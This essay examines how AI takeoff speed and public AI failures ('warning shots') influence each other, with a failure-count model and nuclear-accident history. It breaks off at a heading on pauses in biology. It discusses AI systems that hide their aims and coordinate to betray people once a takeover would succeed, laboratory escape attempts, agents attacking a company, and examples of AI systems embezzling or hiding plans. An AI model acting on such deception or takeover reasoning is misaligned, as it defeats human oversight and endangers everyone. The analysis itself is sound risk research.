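# How AI takeoff speed and warning shots depend on each other

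## What do takeoff speed and warning shots mean, and how could each affect the other?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, but the length matters for safety, partly because of what people would see along the way. If the takeoff lasts a decade, AI systems may well fail in public many times before they can do irreversible harm, and companies and governments may slow the work down in response. If it lasts a month, there may be few public failures and hardly any time to act on them. The speed of a takeoff therefore affects how many failures people see, and those failures affect how fast AI advances afterwards. A forecaster who estimates the probability of a slow takeoff and the probability of a public disaster that changes policy, then multiplies them to get the probability of both,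 ignores this dependence.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast, in calendar time, AI capability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

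In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed a test based on the economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At 3 percent growth, output takes more than twenty years to double. A slow takeoff under this test would therefore be very fast by historical standards, and a five-year takeoff, which Bostrom would call moderate, could easily count as slow.

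Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely because people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they work out how to build the thing itself. A system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. A slow takeoff in his sense means that AI has more impact before the most powerful systems arrive, not that the impact comes soon. This matters for warning shots because systems that are powerful and widely used, but not yet overwhelming, are the ones that could fail in ways people survive and notice.

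In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects economic output as the measure of takeoff speed. He argues that faster growth and the loss of human control are both effects of AI capabilities, but that different capabilities may cause them, after different delays. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which may take years. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system, even one too expensive for any ordinary business to run. Even less might be enough, such as persuading the authorities that a defective safety scheme works and that its critics are paranoid. Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world output picked up only around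 1850.

He also describes a case in which the test errs in the other direction. A government and a leading company pool the country's computing centres and build a human-level system that costs 10,000 dollars per hour of thought. The system soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output completes a four-year doubling well before it doubles in a single year. Christiano's test classes this takeoff as slow, although people had little chance to react. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds a simpler difficulty, which is that even gradual technical progress will show up in world output as a sudden surge if AI makes up a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative.

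Kokotajlo concedes that his arguments are not conclusive and that the two measures probably correlate. But his arguments do seem to make economic output the wrong measure for judging how much warning there will be, since an AI system can cause a frightening accident long before it visibly affects growth.

He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold before control is lost: smaller failures occur that people can learn from, the AI systems in use are diverse, concern about risk is widespread, many projects share in the progress, and the world is already changing in strange ways. This proposal may capture what people care about when they argue over takeoff, but it is harder to accept here because it makes warning shots part of what "slow" means. The claim that slow takeoffs bring more warning shots would then be true by definition, and no evidence could count against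 it. Measuring takeoff speed in calendar time keeps that claim open to testing.

Speed also differs from continuity, which is whether capability rises without large sudden jumps. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements over AI risk, separates the two and summarises the views of several participants in the debate. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither a discontinuity nor an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster), but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. Christiano expects an explosion without a discontinuity, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, expects both.

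Whether progress looks smooth can depend on what it is measured against. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. But research effort may surge once AI systems can do machine-learning research at expert level, and the paper allows a significant chance of a large jump with respect to calendar time. Legislatures and regulators need calendar time to respond, so smooth progress relative to research effort wouldn't help them much if a decade of that effort fit into a few months.

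### Warning shots, near misses and the point of no return

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of an irreversible catastrophe, that gives evidence of a larger danger. A failure that a company keeps secret doesn't count, however alarming, because nobody outside the company can learn from it. A chatbot publicly giving the wrong train time doesn't count either, because the error isn't evidence of a larger danger.

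Other definitions depend on how people respond to an event. In the forum question *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world and gets as far as North Korea before being stopped. One commenter preferred to require that half of all capabilities researchers stop work for six months or more, because people who merely change their minds might decide to build advanced AI first, believing they know how to fix that particular failure. Another commenter thought Kokotajlo's definition was too strict, since even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for pandemics, and suggested that AI employees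 embezzling funds or AI soldiers deserting would make the problem clear to most people.

The lower bar is more useful here, as is a definition that leaves out the event's effect. If an event counts as a warning shot only when researchers stop work, then warning shots slow AI down by definition. Kokotajlo's account of slow takeoff has the same problem, except that it builds the link into the definition of takeoff. The response, meaning what developers, governments or the public do because of a warning shot, is separate and may slow progress, speed it up or leave it unchanged.

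Two related terms are easy to confuse with "warning shot". A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard that held. It becomes a warning shot only if people outside learn of it and it is evidence of a larger danger. A fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that action is due, so that nobody looks foolish for acting. A warning shot might fall short of creating common knowledge if it convinces every minister in a cabinet privately but leaves each of them waiting for the others to speak.

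The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can avert a catastrophe. It may come well before any harm is visible. Kokotajlo describes it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He thinks this could be the day a developer deploys a dangerous system, the day its training ends, or years before either. He adds that it will probably be a stretch of time rather than a single day.

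Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines one way of reaching it, in which governments lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they want to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Once a dangerous model exists, states have no reliable way to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, by 3 to 60 times a year on the estimates Barnett cites, and no government can make researchers forget those algorithms. He finds no clear marker for when any of this has gone too far, so he recommends acting early. The world could still survive by luck after governments lost the ability to restrain AI.

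*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that humanity could cross the point of no return contentedly and without noticing, and that a useful warning shot has to come before it. The warning shot has to precede that point by at least the response lag, which is the time between a warning shot and the moment the response takes effect. If drafting and enforcing a rule takes two years, a failure eighteen months before the point of no return comes too late for that rule, however many people it convinces. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that with very short timelines, the window for adjusting policy as evidence accumulates may be narrow.

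### What "more frequent" failures could mean

The claim that a slow takeoff brings more frequent failures could mean more failures per year, more per step of capability, or more in total before the point of no return. One of these can rise while another falls. Suppose capability has to climb ten equal steps before the point of no return, which takes ten years in a slow takeoff and one year in a fast one. Suppose also that the slow takeoff produces two visible failures a year. The number of failures in the fast takeoff depends on what causes them. Each new capability might bring failures because developers release something they do not fully understand, or failures might build up with time in use, as more people run the same systems in more situations.

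| Takeoff | Failures per year | Failures per step | Total before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, ten years | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Fast, one year, if failures come with each new capability | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Fast, one year, if failures come with time in use | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could both be right when one expects a fast takeoff to be full of accidents and the other expects it to be quiet. A person reading the news would notice failures per year, while an engineer who wants to know how much evidence each advance brings would look at failures per step. Whether anybody can change course depends mostly on the total number of failures that happen early enough to respond to. If a response takes two years, sixteen of the twenty failures in the slow takeoff come in time, assuming they are evenly spread, but none in the fast takeoff do,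 even when the totals are equal. From here on, "more warning shots" means a larger total before the point of no return, unless a rate is given.

### The two links

The warning link is the claim that a faster takeoff leads to fewer warning shots before the point of no return. Whether this holds is disputed, particularly for AI systems that would hide their intentions until they could succeed.

The response link is the effect of warning shots on later AI progress. If it works as people hope, it is also negative, with more warning shots leading to slower progress afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a rogue AI system carrying out a cyberattack in the late 2020s that takes down critical infrastructure and causes hundreds of deaths. Governments recognise the attack as an early sign of much larger problems and agree to restrict the size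 of new training runs, which could mean slowing down or stopping altogether. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that a conspicuous failure would affect politics by turning misaligned AI from an abstract fear into a reasonable concern. Both are arguments about what could happen, not evidence that it would. There are also arguments the other way. For example, in a game-theoretic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot reduces the pressure to race only if it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose.

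Two negative links make a self-reinforcing loop, in which a small initial difference in speed grows. If takeoff begins a little more slowly than expected, more failures come to light in time, the response slows progress further, and the extra years bring more failures. If it begins a little faster, fewer failures come to light, so there is less resistance and progress stays fast. If only one of the links were negative, the loop would counteract the initial difference. For example, if failures made governments race harder, a slow start would bring more failures, which would then speed up progress. How far the difference grows depends on the strength of the links, and a weak loop adds only a little to the effects of technology and investment.

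The speed of AI progress and AI failures can affect each other without paradox, because each cause comes before its effect. The speed in one year affects the failures of that year, those failures affect the speed a year or two later, and so on. This seems circular only when "speed" refers to the whole period, since a failure cannot change the speed of the progress that led up to it. People can also react to a failure they expect, but then the expectation is the cause, and it too comes before the reaction.

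"Takeoff speed" can therefore refer to two quantities: the baseline speed, which technology and investment would produce if nobody responded to warning shots, and the realised speed, which includes the effect of those responses. If the ten-step climb has a baseline speed of one step every six months, the baseline takeoff lasts five years. Suppose a serious public failure occurs at the second step, after one year. The response takes effect a year later, when four steps are complete, and halves the pace. The remaining six steps then take six years, so the realised takeoff lasts eight years.

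If the baseline is instead one step a month, with the same failure at the second step and the same response lag, the failure comes after two months and the response would take effect in month fourteen. The climb ends in month ten, before the response can slow it, so the realised speed equals the baseline. The response therefore stretches the slower takeoff from six times the length of the faster one to almost ten times. This counts only one failure, and the three extra years in the slower case would leave room for others.

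## Does a slower takeoff give more warning?

The simplest reason to expect more warning from a slower takeoff is that AI systems would spend longer in the range of capability where they can do visible, serious harm but people can still correct them. Most failures below this range are too trivial to be evidence of a larger danger, and failures above it come too late to correct. The number of warning shots then depends on how often systems fail visibly within the range and how long they take to pass through it.

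### Counting the failures

Let c stand for capability, v for the speed at which it rises, in units of capability per year, and h for the number of visible failures per year. A small step in capability, dc, takes dc/v years, and people should expect h × dc/v failures in that time. Adding up the steps from the bottom of the range to the top gives the expected number of warning shots:

N = ∫ (h/v) dc

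If h and v stay constant, N equals h times the number of years the passage takes. At two failures a year, a four-year passage gives eight failures and a six-month passage gives one.

These are averages, so the actual number could be higher or lower. If failures occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−N), where N is the average. This chance is about 0.03 percent for the four-year passage and 37 percent for the six-month one, so even the fast passage has a 63 percent chance of at least one warning shot. But if a response takes a year to take effect, an average of six failures in the slow passage happen early enough to matter, while none do in the fast passage because it ends before any response could work.

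All of this assumes that failures build up with time. They might instead come with each new capability, as in the earlier ten-step example. In that case h rises in proportion to speed (h = kv, where k is the number of failures per unit of capability), and N is k times the width of the range, whatever the speed. If the range is wide enough for eight failures, people will see eight on average whether crossing it takes four years or six months. Speed then matters only because the response lag takes up a larger share of a shorter passage.

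| Length of passage | Failures, if they come with time | Chance of none | Of these, in time for a one-year lag | Failures, if they come with capability | Of these, in time for a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 | 0.03% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 years | 4 | 1.8% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 year | 2 | 14% | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1 | 37% | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Failures probably come from both time in use and new capabilities. Suppose time in use causes one failure a year, and new capabilities cause four over the whole takeoff. A four-year takeoff then has eight failures and a six-month takeoff has 4.5, so going eight times as fast removes less than half of the warnings.

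The rate of two failures a year is invented, and a constant rate is doubtful. Failures may cluster, as when one flaw affects many products in the same week. If they come in bunches of four, the slow passage has two bunches on average, and the chance of seeing no failures rises from 0.03 percent to about 14 percent. A slow takeoff might also lower h, because developers have longer to find and fix problems before release.

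A more serious problem is that h might be close to zero for reasons unrelated to speed. If a forecaster thinks h is equally likely to be two a year or zero, the chance of no warning is about 50 percent in the four-year passage and 68 percent in the six-month one. Speed still makes a difference, but a much smaller one than in the original figures of 0.03 percent and 37 percent.

People who expect no useful warning often conflate three arguments. The first is that progress will be too fast for failures to occur, or for anyone to respond to them in time. The second is that dangerous systems will hide their aims and behave well until they can win. The third is that plenty of failures will occur but none will make it common knowledge that action is due. Only the first requires a fast takeoff. Concealment pushes h towards zero for the failures that matter most, and if h is zero, N is zero however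 long the passage lasts. A lack of common knowledge doesn't change N, but it breaks the response link, which could happen even in a takeoff lasting decades.

### Why gradual progress might bring warnings

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is also a reason to expect warnings, because slightly worse versions of dangerous systems should come first and fail in smaller ways. Kokotajlo has listed Christiano among those who see a good chance that an AI system will try and fail to take over the world before another succeeds, though he said he might have misunderstood Christiano's view.

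The alignment researcher Rohin Shah compares AI systems to people, who lie without waiting until they are able to take over the world. Some are caught, so everybody knows that deception happens. Shah sees no reason why AI systems should be different unless their capabilities jump. He would expect a system to do something like trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, and he would call that a warning shot.

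He also lists several ways people could discover a deceptive system. It might be too incompetent for anyone to call it aligned or misaligned, but still do something bad enough to show how a more capable version would behave. It might carry out a deceptive plan badly. It might expect its developers to replace it and so try a plan it knows will probably fail. Or a person or another AI system might expose it convincingly.

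A slower takeoff gives more warning partly because companies often retrain and replace their models. A system with aims of its own can't count on keeping them, or on still running, until it is strong enough to succeed. It may have to choose between acting now, when it will probably fail, and losing its chance. A longer takeoff puts more generations of systems in this position.

Capabilities are also jagged, so a system can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. A takeover would require many abilities at once, so a system that is very good at hacking but bad at judging its own position might overestimate its chances and fail in public. Jaggedness could also lead to warnings through misuse, when someone gets expert help with one dangerous task from a system that is not yet a threat by itself.

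### Systems that hide their aims

Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, expects no warning shot for deception by default. He thinks advanced AI systems will closely resemble one another, because companies copy successful systems, adapt them with further training and use each generation to help build the next. If the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, the others will probably be deceptive too, with similar goals. They could all wait for the best moment and turn on people at once, leaving no chance of recovery. The threat of replacement would not force a system to act early, because its replacement would probably have similar goals. Hubinger notes that this resemblance does not imply a fast or a slow takeoff.

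Shah disputed the resemblance because two systems may share an algorithm but learn from very different data when developers adapt each one to its task, and he expects alignment to depend on that data. He also thought Hubinger was relying on a discontinuity without admitting it. If AI systems as a group go from hardly deceiving anyone to coordinating a successful betrayal, their combined capability has jumped, and the usual arguments against jumps apply to a group as much as to a single system. Hubinger replied that his argument required only coordination, and that systems able to coordinate could simply wait.

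Kokotajlo defended Hubinger with an argument that seems to work without any jump. He separated three abilities that might all improve smoothly: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. But if systems become good at deceiving people and judging their chances before they can take over, they will not try until they are likely to succeed. The first attempt anyone sees will then probably succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, in which the sailors keep quiet while morale falls, dislike of the captain grows and each learns that the others feel the same. These changes are all gradual, but the captain still gets no failed mutiny as a warning.

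Shah asked why such systems wouldn't deceive people about smaller things. Kokotajlo answered that smaller deceptions would bring punishment. If a system tricked a chief executive out of the company's money, the executive would try to recover it, or at least shut the system down. He granted that there were exceptions, since the system might use the money to lobby for legal personhood or to build a copy of itself in North Korea, or it might have a short-term goal and not care what happened afterwards. Shah replied that the same reasoning would show that no human ever deceives another until able to take over the world, which is false. Kokotajlo answered that humans live in conditions much like a slow takeoff in which power is spread among many different agents. He too would expect warnings in such a takeoff, but he thought most of the likely futures were not like that.

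By the end, their views were closer than they had first seemed. Shah accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but thought this mattered little for predicting the future. Kokotajlo accepted that people would probably see various lesser failures, but expected these to make institutions only moderately more cautious, while Shah expected a major increase in caution. This disagreement is about the response link, and evidence about takeoff speed would not settle it.

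Some of the dispute also came from different definitions of a warning shot. Hubinger counted only obvious, real-world harm from a system in use, while Shah counted anything that could create consensus among experts, including deception that developers catch in the laboratory. Hubinger thought Shah's definition missed an important distinction, which he compared to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

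When Kokotajlo asked for numbers, Shah gave estimates for warning shots of increasing severity. He assumed that there would be no discontinuity and that nobody would have solved the problem in practice by the time systems capable of the harm in question were doing a significant amount of work.

| Severity | One of Shah's examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, mostly a loss of trust | An assistant claims it can't use a scheduling tool because it prefers email | 95% |
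| Moderate, comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | A system blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone | 60% |
| An attempted takeover that fails | A system tries to take over the world and people stop it | 20% |

These estimates are one person's judgement from the days of GPT-3, an early large language model. Shah said the 20 percent reflected little more than his reluctance to give an extreme value to something so hard to predict. The estimates also don't show how much takeoff speed matters, because he gave no matching figures for a fast takeoff. He said he struggled to imagine one coherently, but when he tried, he put the chance of catastrophe at something like 80 percent.

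In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which ruled out the earlier view that people would see nothing at all. But such cases don't refute Kokotajlo's argument, which concerns systems good enough at deception and self-assessment to avoid such incidents. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write, because a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people stop it. Any disaster that serves as a warning must therefore come from a much less capable system.

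If they are right, the failures people see will come disproportionately from the systems least like the ones people should fear, and people may learn the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies could conclude that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. Or they could blame the attack on a system too stupid to notice that the terrorist had tricked it, and conclude that the next one should be smarter. A large N is less reassuring if most of the failures it counts can be misread in these ways.

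Expecting gradual warnings could also make developers less careful. Kokotajlo described a hypothetical company with an impressive new system that critics fear is already deceptive and perhaps able to take over the world. The company replies that jumps are unlikely and that nobody has yet seen a warning shot, so any problems will be mild. It then releases the system. Shah thought this quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself, at least against the claim that the system could cause an existential catastrophe.

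A slower takeoff might still help researchers catch AI systems that hide their aims, though not by producing more attempted takeovers. A system's ability to hide its aims presumably rises with its capability, while researchers need time to invent and test ways of finding hidden aims. If each step in capability took longer, they would have a better chance of exposing a deceptive system before it acts, provided people used the time for that research. Hubinger agreed that resemblance among AI systems does not make such exposure less likely, although he would not call it a warning shot.

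### Signs that never become common knowledge

Even if takeoff is slow and AI systems fail openly, people may do nothing, because they can't be sure from any of the failures that others will act too. Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2017 essay about why there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment on how people react to smoke. The psychologists Latane and Darley (1968, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*) asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported it. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in more than 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups reported it, or 38 percent, and only one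 of their 24 members did so in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. Yudkowsky's figures for lone students and groups of three match the original study. He adds that only 10 percent reported the smoke when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

In his interpretation, each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people trying to look calm. That may not explain the whole delay. According to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people working alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20, so some of the delay came before anyone had any fear to hide. Eight groups is also a small sample, though Yudkowsky says he has read several replications and variations and found the effect very large.

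He argues that a fire alarm gets people moving by creating common knowledge, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He thinks people who want to put off work on AI safety until AGI is closer are waiting for a similar signal, and he gives several reasons why they shouldn't.

A distant danger can still call for action today. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that if astronomers saw an alien fleet due to land in thirty years, nobody would wait for it to come closer before thinking about what to do. Even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading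 project know less than its members do, so AGI may look decades away to most experts when it is nearly finished.

Yudkowsky also thinks that experts judge the future by how hard their current work is, although better tools will soon make that work easy. He estimates that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier. He doubts that confident long-range forecasts rest on any real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

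Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers as evidence. One group gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. Another group, asked a very similar question about every task, gave the same chance for 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were producing estimates they had no way of making. But the first group had just answered questions about when machines would take over particular occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent with those answers. The gap still shows that the forecasts were fragile, though perhaps less dramatically than he suggests.

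He mainly argues that signs of AGI will always be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Sceptics can likewise say that any later achievement was easier to automate than expected. He thinks many experts will accept that AGI is near only once they personally see how to build it, their own work stops feeling difficult, or a system strikes them as intelligent in conversation. He expects this to happen too late, with people remaining about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. He also doubts that institutions that have handled the problem badly so far would handle it well after one more sign.

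His examples don't establish his claim, since he picks two inventions that surprised their inventors and leaves out the ones that arrived on schedule. But one of his predictions has held up well. He expected sceptics to point out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation, and chatbots have since become good at conversation, yet people still disagree about how close AGI is. The essay also discusses signs that AGI is coming, not accidents. A disaster that killed many people might create common knowledge in a way that a victory at chess or Go cannot, though people could still disagree about what caused it and what it meant for more capable systems.

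In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts accepts that embarrassment probably makes people less cautious than they should be, but denies that they usually escape danger through a sudden moment of common knowledge. Even fires don't seem to work that way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do. If alarms sometimes fail to make people leave, someone who hears one can't be sure that everyone else considers it normal to leave, so the alarm can't reliably create common knowledge.

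Grace suspects that alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people up, make an unbearable noise, carry the authority of a fire brigade or a university, and give a cautious person something to cite besides a hunch. Most of these can work by degrees. Normally, she says, one person mentions an odd smell, another agrees, a third goes to look, and concern rises or falls as they compare impressions. People became cautious about the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons, and as far as she can tell, no single moment made that caution acceptable. Someone worried about AI can already cite surveys in which the median researcher gives a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

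She also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment were wrong. There was no fire, so the people who stayed put had judged the danger correctly. Perhaps people on their own are too nervous, and company calms them down. This is a reasonable doubt about the experiment, but it isn't very reassuring about AI, where a group that stays calm might be ignoring a real danger.

One reader of *Beyond fire alarms* objected that Grace had shown only that fire alarms are rare, which Yudkowsky could accept. The important question is whether people coordinate well without them, and the reader thought that COVID-19, the Challenger disaster and Chernobyl suggested they do not. Grace's examples and the reader's are both selected cases, so we can't tell from them how often gradual concern is enough. Grace herself says that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

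If Yudkowsky is right, extra years bring more signs of danger but no clear signal to act, so a slow takeoff may do little to help people act together. If Grace is right, extra time helps, because concern has to spread through many conversations before an institution acts on it. If that takes four rounds of evidence and argument at six months each, a four-year takeoff leaves two years to act afterward, while a six-month takeoff allows only one round.

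Slow progress could also make each new sign easier to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have already tried to escape in laboratory tests, rarely and in contrived conditions, and that the world mostly ignored it. They expect people to dismiss it as old news when later systems try a little harder. A fast takeoff would give people less time to get used to such behaviour, but also less time to respond.

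Grace's most practical suggestion is that people can build alarms. A fire alarm works partly because somebody decided in advance that everyone must leave when it rings. An AI company could likewise give a staff member authority to halt a project when certain signs appear, so that nobody has to seem frightened in order to stop. This could shorten the response lag at any takeoff speed, but people have to set it up before the signs appear, and a slower takeoff gives them more time to do so.

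## When do accidents slow a technology down?

Extra warnings will slow AI only if people act on them. Other technologies have a much longer history of accidents, which gives some idea of how often, how strongly and how soon people act. A few accidents have brought an industry close to a halt within months, but most have changed little. Biologists once paused their own work even though nothing had gone wrong.

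### Why most accidents change little

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined it in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed its definition so that researchers could measure such events. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm must also fall mainly on one place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much effect an event will have.

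Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They lead to new policy much less often. In Kingdon's account, new policy needs a problem that people have noticed, a solution that somebody has already worked out, and a political climate that favours the solution. A disaster may do no more than get the problem noticed. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own explanations and remedies.

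Delay also helps the people who oppose change. The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which alarm at a newly discovered problem fades as people realise what a solution would cost. Birkland's draft conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) points out that opponents can exploit this by slowing the process until the alarm has passed. Opponents may also start with an advantage. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones explained long periods without change by "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Even when a legislature passes a law after a disaster, the law may only give existing programmes more money.

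Disasters do sometimes change a great deal. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 transformed aviation security around the world. Birkland thinks that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but don't create new policies by themselves. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event rarely leads to change, which more often comes after several similar failures. If the same is true of AI, the number of warning shots matters as well as the severity of the worst one, and a slow takeoff has the advantage of leaving more time for them.

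### Nuclear power

US orders for nuclear reactors had collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island, although nuclear power seems to be the clearest example of a technology that accidents stopped. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 42 orders in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down. American utilities and government agencies had ordered 259 reactors by then, and they ordered no more for at least the next 24 years.

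| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Reactors operable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1973 | 124 | 7 | 43 | 42 |
| 1974–1978 | 41 | 46 | 69 | 70 |
| 1979–1983 | 0 | 54 | 2 | 81 |
| 1984–1988 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 109 |

The main confounder is money. In the second half of 1974, years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities announced they would defer about half of all nuclear projects, and they cancelled nine reactors. A report from the time, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, blamed worsening finances and lower forecasts of energy demand. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of new construction between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and earlier building delays. As an industry body, the association has a reason to play down the accident, although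 it does call Three Mile Island a major setback.

From 1975 to 1978, buyers ordered only 13 reactors. The accident therefore can't have prevented many orders unless demand was about to recover. It seems to have had more effect on reactors already on order. Regulators issued 13 construction permits in 1978, two in 1979 and none in later years. They granted no full-power operating licences in 1979 but started again in 1980. But cancellations rose only from 46 in the five years before 1979 to 54 in the five years after.

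Meanwhile, companies kept finishing reactors they had already started. The number in operation rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and their output more than doubled between 1980 and 1990. Judging the response by how much nuclear power Americans used would have suggested that the accident had no effect.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 new reactors a year came online in the 15 years before it, compared with four a year by five years after. Much of this fall probably reflects decisions made before the accident, so it isn't strong evidence that Chernobyl slowed nuclear power. Even recent Chinese reactors have taken four to six years to build, so to match the earlier rate in 1991, many reactors would have had to start construction before the accident. DIW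 Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the decline in new construction to 1975.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find that the growth of nuclear power slowed immediately after Chernobyl and stayed slower, mostly in democracies. They think the fossil-fuel industry used public fear to weaken a competitor. The industry's donations to congressional candidates rose after the accident, and members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other threats to public safety.

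The paper is a preliminary draft. Buyers had also placed the last American reactor order eight years before Chernobyl, so in the United States the accident could at most have prevented a recovery in orders. But the paper's explanation would help explain why countries responded differently, including why France kept building. An accident may have more effect where wealthy opponents already want to stop the technology and only need a better argument. AI has critics, but it's less obvious that a rival industry would gain as much from stopping it.

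Chernobyl was also hard to hide. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and it acknowledged the accident publicly on 28 April, after Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. A dangerous failure inside an AI company might leave no trace that outsiders could detect.

The response to the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 was faster. Japan shut down its 54 reactors, which had supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. The earthquake and tsunami disabled several. Operators had to stop each of the others for inspection about every 13 months, and local leaders could withhold their agreement to a restart, so most of the fleet could close without a new law. Germany closed half of its nuclear plants after the accident, but the accident's effect is hard to separate from that of earlier policy. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power,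 and its government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The accident returned the country to the older policy and sped it up, much as Birkland would expect.

It is still hard to say how much any of these accidents slowed nuclear power by itself. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric studies of the question. The American figures suggest that simple comparisons of the years before and after an accident can greatly exaggerate its effect.

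### Two pauses in biology

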